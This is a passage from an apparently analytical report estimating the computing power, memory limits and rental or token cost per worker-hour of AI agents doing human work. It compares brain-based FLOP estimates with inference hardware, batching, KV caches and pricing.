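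- **A hundredfold for timing.** A neuron also does computation when it "decides" not to fire, and it could fire about 100 times a second. They compared counting only the spikes to measuring the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s.

This gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for one worker. If an H100 can do 10^15 useful FLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour, both described as optimistic assumptions, one worker would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. All the chips in Epoch AI's count for OpenAI could run three or four workers at 10^20 FLOP/s each, or a third of one worker at 10^21.

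The hundredfold increase for timing is hard to justify as a correction to Carlsmith, because his estimate already includes a separate allowance for firing decisions. The thousandfold increase for complexity has better support, but it depends heavily on one study. Synapses also do much besides computing, which could explain many of their proteins.

It might take many artificial neurons to imitate a real one, but also many real neurons to imitate an artificial one. When critics pressed him on the estimate, Sanders accepted that he might lower it by a factor of 10 to 100 for reasons like this. He said this would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% chance of an AI that costs less than $25 an hour.

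Energy is another problem for the estimate. Even a perfect computer would need about 24 watts to do 10^21 ordinary 8-bit operations a second at body temperature, which is more than the whole brain uses. The lower figure of 10^20 is still five times the limit that Christiano derived from the brain's use of ATP. Sanders replied that this kind of limit needn't apply, because an operation doesn't have to erase its inputs. This is true in principle, but the brain shows no sign of working that way.

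The most persuasive objection to the estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s comes from what AI systems can already do. The estimate works out to between 10^9 and 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Kimi K3 writes ten tokens a second with 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which by this standard is equivalent to 200 to 2,000 neurons, a range that includes the roundworm's 302. When a reader made a similar comparison with GPT-3, Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer didn't believe a model should behave like a brain of the corresponding size. But if comparing computing power with neurons fails for language, it is hard to see why it should be reliable for the rest of a person's work.

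Critics made the same argument about driving. If driving uses 1% of the brain, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure implies that it should take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, but the computers in self-driving cars did about 10^14 at the time. Sanders replied that the cars were still worse than people in heavy snow, on unmapped roads, or when a firefighter was waving traffic around a burning car. Making them as robust as a human driver might take orders of magnitude more computation. This reply is fair, and it applies to office work too, since an agent that can do most of a job with little computation may still be far from doing all of it.

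Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the computing power required as almost completely unknown, and don't conclude that an AI must match the brain. They give a 10% chance to each of ten values from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more. They are at least 99% sure that if AI can do nearly all human work at human cost by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than a brain.

Their forecast therefore depends less on the brain figure than on where they centre the range of possibilities. Only the lowest of their ten values, which they give a 10% chance, covers all the requirements in the table for OpenAI, apart from the upper part of Carlsmith's range. One reader estimated that allowing for uncertainty about the brain's computation would double or triple the 16%. The forecast also dates from 2023, before there were useful logs of agents doing hours of human work. Those logs leave out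 much human work, but they make it hard to defend giving such low requirements only a 10% chance today.

### Why the brain figure is neither a floor nor a ceiling

An AI could need much less computing power than the brain figure if it has a more efficient way of doing the same work, as computers do with long multiplication. A particular AI could also need more, because the programs companies build may be far less efficient than the best possible one. Barak saw no reason to expect a network to get the same ability from each parameter as a brain does. He thought models made up for weaker reasoning by taking in enormous amounts of data, which requires more parameters.

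For example, if an agent running on Kimi K3 tries so many failed approaches that it uses 300 million tokens of new text on a day's work, it needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is twice the usual estimate for the human brain, even though a better program could do the same work with less computing power.

### What would settle the argument

An agent that took over a whole job would be the best test, particularly if it ran on an open model whose size we know. The brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for Kimi K3 to process about 140 million new tokens in an eight-hour day, not counting text stored from earlier steps. The agents that did analysts' work processed 0.7 to 3.1 million new tokens a day. If an agent did everything an analyst does for months, including the parts that demonstrations leave out, and still processed only a few million new tokens a day, the brain figure would be far too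 high for that job.

The opposite result would be that models gain the missing skills only by using much more computation. If the first model to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees used 20 times as many FLOP per task as the models that failed, that would suggest the current estimates are low because they leave out the most demanding parts of the work. A single jump of this size could be due to an inefficient first attempt, so the evidence would be weaker if later models needed less.

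Comparing long tasks with short ones would also help. If agents need about the same number of tokens per human hour on a month-long project as on a one-hour task, current token counts are a reasonable guide to whole jobs. If the number keeps rising as projects get longer, today's figures could be far too low, even if longer projects require no new skills.

Physical work is a harder test of the low estimates, because it depends on the abilities that brains have had the longest to develop. A robot that could do a plumber's job in unfamiliar houses with 10^13 FLOP/s would show that even these abilities don't need as much computation as a brain performs. If well-built robots kept failing until their computers reached 10^15 FLOP/s or more, estimates based on the brain would look much more useful, at least for physical jobs.

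Discoveries about neurons could change estimates based on the brain, but not the amount of computing power that existing AI agents need. If a single living neuron passed the test that Beniaguev and colleagues proposed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have a much better case for 10^20 FLOP/s. But an agent that now fixes a bug with 10^13 FLOP/s per worker would still need only 10^13.

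## Whether arithmetic or memory sets the limit

Every estimate so far counts arithmetic. But a chip has to fetch a number from memory before it can multiply it, and when a language model writes text, the fetching often takes longer than the multiplying. The number of workers a chip can run may therefore depend on its memory, and a count based only on FLOP could be far too high.

AI chips keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor. HBM is limited by its capacity, the number of bytes it can hold, and its bandwidth, the number it can deliver per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines both limits for Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, running on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. The rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second, hold 13.4 terabytes and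 read 576 terabytes a second. It can therefore do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. It stores some intermediate results for each token so that it can compare later tokens with that token without redoing the work. These stored results are called the KV cache, where "KV" stands for "keys and values".

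In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chips have to read the weights and the whole KV cache from memory again.

Chips can load the next batch of numbers while they calculate with the current one, so a stage takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs:

**time = the longer of (FLOP ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)**

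Arithmetic sets the limit in prefill, the stage when the model processes the prompt. For one prompt of 8,000 tokens, the rack in theory needs about 1 millisecond for the arithmetic and 0.9 milliseconds to read all the weights, which fill 500 gigabytes (a trillion parameters at four bits each). With 100 prompts, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds, but reading the weights still takes 0.9 because the chips read them once for the whole batch.

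During decode, the chips read 16 gigabytes of active weights to write one token for one user, and they use each weight for one multiplication and one addition. That is four operations per byte read, but the rack could do 1,250 in the time it takes to read a byte. The arithmetic units are therefore busy only about 1/300 of the time.

### Sharing the weights between many users

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means writing the next token for many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares it to putting several passengers on one bus. The chips read the weights once per step and use them for every user in the batch. But each user has a different conversation, and so a separate KV cache, which nobody else can share:

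**time per step = (bytes of weights + users × bytes of cache per user) ÷ bandwidth**

Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6's cache at 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35,000 bytes per token. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context, the longest of the three lengths Epoch AI considers, has a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, the rack has room for about 2,900 of these caches, or 40 per chip.

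Real racks don't reach their peak bandwidth. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with measured runs, it found that the chips achieved about 30% of it, and that each step also took a fixed 5 milliseconds for things like communication between chips. With those two corrections, the formula gives these results for agents with 128,000 tokens of context:

| Agents on the rack | Agents per chip | Weights read per step | Caches read per step | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, whole rack |
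|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 500 GB | 450 GB | 95 | 9,500 |
| 300 | 4 | 500 GB | 1,300 GB | 64 | 19,000 |
| 800 | 11 | 500 GB | 3,600 GB | 35 | 28,000 |
| 2,800 | 39 | 500 GB | 12,500 GB | 12 | 35,000 |

Going from 100 agents to 800 triples the rack's output, because more agents share the weights. Increasing the number further to 2,800 adds only another quarter, because by then almost all the data the rack reads comes from caches, and each extra agent adds its own cache.

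Memory bandwidth is the limit when agents write at 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. A chip can run 11 agents at that speed. Multiplying by the parameters uses only 0.25% of the rack's peak arithmetic speed. Comparing each new token with 128,000 earlier ones takes much more arithmetic, but scaling up Epoch AI's figures suggests that writing would still use at most about a quarter of what the rack can do in practice.

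An agent working overnight could run more slowly because nobody is waiting for it. At 12 tokens per second, it would still write faster than the 8.4 tokens per second that Epoch AI takes as the speed of human thought, and the chip could then run 39 agents at once.

Designers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 stores its cache in a compressed form that is much smaller but requires three or four times as much arithmetic to compare tokens during decode. This is usually worthwhile, since the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

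### Speed against total output

The same rack can look very powerful or very weak depending on how many people share it. MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard tests of AI hardware, published results in November 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) sets two of them side by side:

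| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Wait for the first token (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 804 | under 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 32 | 48,929 | under 9.2 seconds |

Each user gets text five times as fast in the first case, but the system produces 61 times as much text in total in the second. The FLOP needed per token hardly change, so nearly all of the difference in total output comes from how much of its arithmetic capacity the hardware uses.

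Forecasts that describe AI workers as both numerous and very fast therefore need careful reading. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at hundreds of tokens per second. A company can run that many copies at that speed, but it needs more chips than it would to produce the same total number of tokens with slower copies.

### Why so much of the arithmetic goes unused

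The need to read caches explains much of the low utilisation during inference, which Epoch AI assumes is 5% to 30%. Engineers have two main ways to raise utilisation.

One way to use idle hardware is to mix the stages, which engineers call chunked prefill. Decode leaves the arithmetic units idle and prefill leaves the memory idle, so chips can work on one user's prompt while they write another user's answer. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack then needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. Memory takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch plus half a millisecond per request. The two times are equal at about 870 requests, and adding more requests beyond that slows every user's response without raising total throughput. With 25,000 tokens of input, they are equal at only 130 requests, because the arithmetic of comparing tokens grows with the square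 of the prompt's length.

The other is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. Each correct guess saves the large model a full reading of the weights and caches. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of decode but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. In the example with 128,000 tokens of context, tripling the speed of decode would move the limit from memory bandwidth to memory capacity. The chip could then run about 40 agents, the most its memory can hold, and its arithmetic units would also be fairly busy.

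Epoch AI calibrated its model on 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, and found that its formulas overestimated real output by a factor of five on average. The chips reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed but only 30% of their theoretical memory bandwidth. Because memory falls further short, the crossover moves from 870 requests to roughly 4,500, before any speculative decoding. Bandwidth therefore limits real racks in many cases where theory predicts that arithmetic would. The 30% figure also includes the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the model doesn't treat separately.

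Some capacity also goes unused at night, because operators need enough chips for the busiest working hours. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak times and rewarded them for working at other times, which spreads the load.

### Text the model has already read

Agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion, Downing reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026). Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed.

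If the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous step, the model only has to run prefill on the new text. With 95% of a 128,000-token prompt in the cache, the model processes only 6,400 tokens, which cuts the arithmetic of prefill by roughly nine tenths.

Keeping an agent's cache avoids repeating the prefill but takes up memory. An agent session alternates between calling the model, running tools and waiting, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference*. While an agent waits ten minutes for a test to finish, the provider can leave the agent's 4.5-gigabyte cache in HBM, where it takes up space that a working agent could use. The provider can also move the cache to slower, cheaper memory and bring it back later, or delete it and repeat the prefill.

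Epoch AI assumes that every request starts without a cache, so its estimates of world capacity show how much this matters. If all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate the following amounts. The last column divides each total by the number of chips and by 35 tokens per second.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Sessions per chip |
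|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 170 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 4 |

The last row gives 4 sessions per chip, while the earlier example gave 11 for the same context length. The earlier example assumed that the agent's whole context was already cached. In the table, the model has to process 128 input tokens for each token it writes, so arithmetic is the limit.

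Real agents fall in between. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that 80% of an agent's input comes from the cache, which leaves about 5 new tokens to read for each one written. At that ratio, the 800 agents in the earlier example would use about a fifth of the rack's practical arithmetic capacity for reading, and memory would still be the limit. SemiAnalysis's own coding agents read about 30 new tokens for each one they wrote, which would take all of the rack's arithmetic capacity or more. Whether arithmetic or memory sets the limit can therefore depend on how many new files an agent opens.

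Older hardware tests used single requests of fixed length, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, call an inaccurate way to measure current workloads. The AgentX benchmark, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, tests chips on traffic typical of coding agents, with up to a million tokens of context, many turns, bursts of activity from sub-agents and pauses for tools. More than 95% of the input comes from the cache. SemiAnalysis spent over $3 million on the dataset and runs the tests on more than 1,000 chips of many types.

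Epoch AI also used the fixed-length tests for its calibration, so its figures for short requests are better supported than its figures for long ones. AgentX should eventually give better numbers for agents per chip. Developers have already used it to guide more than 70 improvements to the software that runs models, and these have changed the numbers AgentX measures.

### Counting agents from the supply of memory

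Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In October 2026, Epoch AI published Jason Li's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which starts from the supply of HBM instead of from FLOP. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the method:

- Project how much HBM manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027.
- Work out how many GB300 chips, or their equivalent, that memory is enough for. A GB300 has about 290 gigabytes.
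- Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time. Each agent is a session that never stops, on a model such as the ones that power Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the hardware could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents if it ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead.

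Each frontier agent thus takes up as much hardware as 11 to 58 agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That ratio is one of the least certain parts of the estimate. Anyone can test an open model on a rack and count the sessions, but the leading companies don't publish the size of their models. The study also uses the cost of an agent-hour, presumably to get around this problem.

Li and Bye convert sessions into working hours, counting each session as 4.2 full-time employees. The frontier agents would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million employees, and the DeepSeek agents would match 8 billion. Even the lowest figure is higher than the number of knowledge workers in the United States, which is about 100 million.

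These are upper limits in some respects. The count includes all the hardware, but OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing capacity to serve users in late 2025. If that share applied everywhere, the range would fall to between 15 and 75 million frontier agents. Li and Bye add that building the data centres could delay the hardware's use.

Companies would also need customers for all this work. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the compute served paying users at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing at their recent rate, they will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Demand may grow faster than that, or there could be a glut of agents.

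The figure of 171 million agents counts sessions on all the world's chips through 2027, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI, which measures one company's output in 2025. A session that writes 35 tokens per second without a break produces about a million tokens in eight hours. SemiAnalysis's agents wrote 23,000 to 100,000 tokens to do a day of an analyst's work, so by that measure one such session does the work of 10 to 44 analysts.

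### Comparing chips by more than FLOP/s

H100-equivalents, the usual unit for a fleet of chips, compare only arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's GB300 rack, for example, does 1.5 times as much four-bit arithmetic as the GB200 rack and has about 1.5 times the memory capacity, but its memory bandwidth is the same. It therefore does prefill 50% faster, but offers almost nothing extra to a company whose agents are waiting for their caches to load, unless the company uses the added capacity to run more agents at a slower speed.

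In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips and gives results in GB300-equivalents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Tracking only FLOP/s would therefore have substantially understated the growth in how many agents the chips could run.

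Tests of whole systems show even larger differences. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. The firm's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives this count per megawatt because power is scarce. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200.

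Faster arithmetic alone can't explain a gap of that size. A GB300 chip's four-bit speed is only about 7.5 times the H200's eight-bit speed, and it uses more power. NVIDIA attributes much of the gap to the fast links that let 72 chips work as one, so a large model's weights take up a smaller share of each chip's memory. NVIDIA sells the rack and chose the comparison it advertises, and "up to" means the gap is smaller at other speeds.

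No single index will suit every job. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each byte of memory and each byte per second of bandwidth, depending on the model and whether the agent is chatting or operating a computer. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from British universities, separates the time a model spends calculating from the time it spends waiting for tools. Its developers say that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

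The tools that agents use run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which could become a third limit. Quartz (2026) cites AMD as saying that data centres for chatbots had one CPU for every four to eight AI chips, but that those for agents are moving towards one CPU per AI chip. AMD sells CPUs, so it has an interest in the trend. Still, an agent that spends half its day compiling software needs a CPU for that work, and none of the token-based estimates include this.

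### How far a FLOP count can be trusted

A FLOP count that includes only the text agents write can greatly overestimate how many agents a chip can run. Writing 35 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6 takes 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A GB200 chip running at 10% of its four-bit peak delivers 10^15 FLOP/s, which by that count is enough for 450 agents. In the example with 128,000 tokens of context, memory limited the chip to 11 agents, or 40 with speculative decoding.

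Counting the new text that agents read removes most of that error. If agents read 5 to 30 new tokens for each one they write, the chip can do enough arithmetic for 14 to 75 agents, which overlaps with the range that memory allows.

The two methods also roughly agree on how many workers' work one chip could do. SemiAnalysis's agents processed 0.7 to 3.1 million new tokens, including those they wrote, for each day of an analyst's work. Processing those tokens with Kimi K2.6 takes 1.6 to 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so a chip at 10% utilisation could do the work of about 150 to 640 analysts. The memory-based method divides the rack's 28,000 tokens per second by the tokens the agents wrote, which gives 110 to 490 analysts per chip.

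This agreement depends on assuming 10% utilisation. A range of 5% to 30% would give anything from 70 to 1,900 analysts per chip. FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable measure of the requirement, to within a factor of ten or so, for a large fleet that serves many agents at moderate speeds. The utilisation figure has to come from similar work on similar chips, because it includes all the effects of memory.

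The measure is much less reliable for unusual workloads. If an agent's context doubles to 256,000 tokens, the most that Kimi K2.6 accepts, a chip can run only half as many agents at the same speed, but the estimate from the rule of two FLOP per active parameter doesn't change. A few agents running very fast also take up far more hardware than you would estimate from their arithmetic.

Memory could matter most for AI workers that learn on the job. Training a model on everything it reads would roughly triple the arithmetic, which seems manageable, but batching works only because every agent uses the same weights. If each worker changed its own weights as it learned, as a brain changes its synapses, each would need a separate 500-gigabyte copy of Kimi K2.6, and the GB200 rack would have room for about 26 workers instead of 800. Engineers could avoid much of this by storing what each worker has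 learned in a small set of extra weights and sharing the rest, if a small set can hold everything a person learns in a job.

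## Rental cost per worker-hour

To turn a requirement in FLOP/s into a cost, we need to know how many chips it takes and how much they cost to rent:

**dollars per worker-hour = required FLOP/s ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) × hourly price of a chip**

The division gives the number of chips that one AI worker uses, which may range from a hundredth of a chip to several hundred. Most companies pay the model's developer for each token instead of renting chips, so the token price gives a second estimate of what a worker-hour costs. This estimate is often about ten times the one based on chip rental.

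### What a chip costs to rent

An H100 chip can cost $1.38 an hour to rent on a small marketplace and $12.29 from one of the largest cloud companies, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Google's list price for a machine with eight H100s is $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per chip. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price as $47.76 an hour for eight, or $5.97 per chip, but customers have to reserve a block of time and pay in advance. Akash, a smaller provider, charges $2.73 per chip. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a market median of about $3.39.

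A reasonable middle price for an H100 is therefore $3.40. Large AI companies may pay less because they sign long contracts at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines posted prices with surveys of contract prices to try to account for this.

Rental prices have risen recently, which is unusual for ageing computer hardware. A surge in demand for chips in 2026 raised H100 rental prices by 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks 17 chip models at 75 providers. The median price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the newest group, which includes NVIDIA's B200 and B300, rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that increase may reflect changes in which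 chips providers list.

### Renting a brain's worth of computation

At 10% utilisation, an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic delivers about 2 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. The usual brain figure then costs:

**10^15 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.1) × $3.40 = 5.05 chips × $3.40 = $17 an hour**

At 40% utilisation, the same work takes a quarter as many chips. That rate is optimistic for a model serving users, since Epoch AI's range for inference is 5% to 30%, but training runs come close to it. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones halves the chip's peak speed and doubles the cost.

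| Number format | Utilisation | H100s per worker | At $3.40 a chip | At Amazon's $5.97 | At Google's $11.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.3 | $4.30 | $7.50 | $14 |
| 8-bit | 10% | 5.1 | $17 | $30 | $56 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 2.5 | $8.60 | $15 | $28 |
| 16-bit | 10% | 10.1 | $34 | $60 | $112 |

The same estimate of the brain's computing power gives rental costs from $4.30 to $112 an hour, a factor of 26, even before allowing for uncertainty in the estimate itself. Using NVIDIA's advertised speed, which assumes sparsity, would halve these costs.

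Newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers. A GB200 does about 10^16 four-bit operations a second, so at 10% utilisation one chip matches the brain figure. That would cost $5.45 an hour at Sarı's median price for the newest group, or $1.36 at 40% utilisation. A GB200 probably rents for more than the median, because the group includes a gaming card that may pull it down. Four bits also may not be enough, since Carlsmith guessed that matching the brain would take 8-bit arithmetic.

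Uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs affects the cost far more than the factors above. At 8-bit precision, 10% utilisation and $3.40 per chip-hour, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a rental cost of 17 cents to $1,700 an hour.

### The thinking rate in dollars

Epoch AI's thinking rate of 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day is 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025, so an hour of thinking cost 30 cents.

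Prices in 2026 vary much more than that. 01.me lists output prices from early in the year that range from $0.42 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3.2 to $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at $15. An hour of thinking costs about 1 cent on DeepSeek, 45 cents on GPT-5.4 and 75 cents on Opus.

Renting the hardware is even cheaper. Kimi K3 needs 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce tokens at this rate. That is about 0.9% of what an H100 delivers at 10% utilisation, and renting that share costs 3 cents an hour.

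However, nobody can rent 0.9% of a chip and run Kimi K3 on it. The model's weights alone fill 18 H100s, and cloud companies usually rent H100s in machines of eight, so the smallest practical installation has 24. That costs $82 an hour, however much work it does. In theory it could do the work of about 2,600 people, but the cost falls to 3 cents per worker-hour only if it runs at full capacity. A company with less work than that is better off paying by the token, which in effect means sharing the chips with the developer's other customers.

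### The task logs in dollars

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 did an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, based on 100,000 to 1 million tokens at $10 per million.

At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens for Opus, the same tokens would cost $2.50 to $25. But this estimate applies the output price to every token, and most of the tokens an agent uses are input. SemiAnalysis paid an average of $0.99 per million tokens for Opus 4.7, because most of its input came from the cache. At that price, the cost falls to $0.10 to $1.

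The choice of price therefore changes the answer 25-fold for the same agent and task. Using actual bills would be safest. SemiAnalysis's agents did a day of analysts' work for roughly $7 to $30, or $0.90 to $3.75 per hour of human work. Their price per token was lower than in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, but they processed more tokens per hour of human work, so the two results are in the same range.

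Renting hardware for the analysts' work would cost about a tenth as much. The work takes 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s on Kimi K3, counting only the new text. That would use 2.5% to 10% of an H100, at a rental cost of 9 to 34 cents an hour. This assumes that Kimi K3 could do the job with as few tokens as Opus, which nobody has tested.

### What an hour of an agent costs

Another way to price AI work is by how long the agent runs. We can calculate this price from figures in Epoch AI's October 2026 study of the agent population.

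- Stewart (2026), in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, gives the study's estimate for Claude Fable 5, which is 30 to 60 million sessions on all the AI chips shipped through 2027.
- Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the hardware for paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current token prices.
- A fifth of 30 million sessions is 6 million. Running all year, they would work 5.3 × 10^10 hours.
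- Dividing $2.6 trillion by those hours gives about $50 per agent-hour.

The upper ends of the two ranges, 60 million sessions and $5.3 trillion, also give $50, so the revenue figure very likely refers to Fable 5.

A Fable 5 session that writes 35 tokens per second costs $50 an hour, about as much as a person, but it matches the output of 10 to 44 of SemiAnalysis's analysts. An hour of one analyst's work would therefore cost $1.10 to $5. This range doesn't independently support the $0.90 to $3.75 above, because both depend on the same few jobs.

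Other agents have cost less per hour. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is $18 per agent-hour, or $2.16 per million tokens. OpenAI covered the cost, so Steinberger had little reason to economise.

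Much of the bill was for extra speed. The same agents would have cost about $300,000 at ordinary speed, or $4 per agent-hour, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That hourly cost is close to what Anthropic spent on inference in its second experiment with automated researchers.

Running an agent on an open model can cut the cost by another factor of ten. Within its memory limits, a GB200 can run about 11 sessions of Kimi K2.6 at once, each with 128,000 tokens of context. The chip rents for $5.45 an hour, so each session costs about 50 cents an hour, a hundredth of the figure for Fable 5. Some of that difference is presumably due to model size, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Fable 5, so we can't separate the effect of size from profit.

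### Why token prices are higher than rental costs

Profit is the most obvious reason. Epoch AI estimates that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Stewart puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year, so customers paid about $1.60 for every dollar Anthropic spent on computing.

The markup on running models must be larger than that, because the $40 billion also includes training. If Anthropic used 44% of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it spent about $18 billion on that and charged customers 3.7 times as much. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that a snapshot doesn't match a quarterly average well.

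Cheap open models leave little room for profit. DeepSeek V3.2 has fewer active parameters than V4-Pro's 49 billion, so a million tokens takes less than 10^17 FLOP at short context lengths. That costs under 50 cents on rented H100s at 10% utilisation, and DeepSeek charged 42 cents. By the same method, a million GPT-5 tokens would cost between 50 cents and $2.90 to produce, depending on the model's size, compared with OpenAI's price of $10.

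Idle chips also add to the cost. A developer needs enough hardware for its busiest hour and pays for it even when demand is low. 01.me assumes that a commercial service uses half of its capacity on average, which doubles the hardware cost of each token. The utilisation figure in the rental formula may not include this, because engineers often measure it while the chips are busy. If a chip reaches 10% utilisation when it is working and is idle half the time, the formula should use 5%.

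Cached input made up 44% of the bill at SemiAnalysis's mix of tokens, but an estimate based on arithmetic treats it as almost free. At least part of the charge covers real costs, since the cache takes up memory and bandwidth. Without the cache discount, the same tokens would have cost $5.07 per million instead of $1.03, so a buyer whose software keeps breaking the cache could pay about five times as much for the same work.

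Each company between the chip factory and the user also adds its own margin. 01.me works through an example for an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month:

| Price after each stage | Per month | Per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | $60 | $0.38 |
| NVIDIA's margin | $240 | $1.50 |
| Power and buildings | $305 | $1.91 |
| Cloud company | $510 | $3.19 |
| Model developer | $980 | $6.13 |
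| Software company that sells the finished product | $2,950 | $18.44 |

The margins are 01.me's assumptions, and real margins vary a great deal. Still, the example shows why people can quote very different costs for the same agent. NVIDIA, a cloud customer and an office manager with a software subscription would each take the cost from a different row.

### What a buyer pays beyond compute

The human time spent checking an agent's work often costs more than the tokens. Epoch AI puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100. At $75 an hour, a three-minute check costs $3.75, as much as the tokens for the most expensive hour of the analysts' work. A 15-minute check costs about $19, and even free tokens would make little difference to the total.

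Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. At Anthropic, 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The median employee there spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Waiting adds little to the compute bill because a waiting agent uses no new tokens, but the company still pays its staff to keep up with the agents.

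Failed attempts add to the cost too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the failed attempts were worthless and used as many tokens as the successful ones, each success would cost 2.2 times as much as a single attempt. In practice, people rescue some failed attempts, which saves tokens but takes up their time. The success rate depends heavily on the job. For example, the agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

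Some jobs also need computers besides the ones running the AI. In most runs of METR's speedrun trial, the experiments cost several times as much as the tokens. For a writing job, the extra cost may be close to zero.

### OpenAI's spending per researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best data on what companies spend on agents. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. By November, some were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

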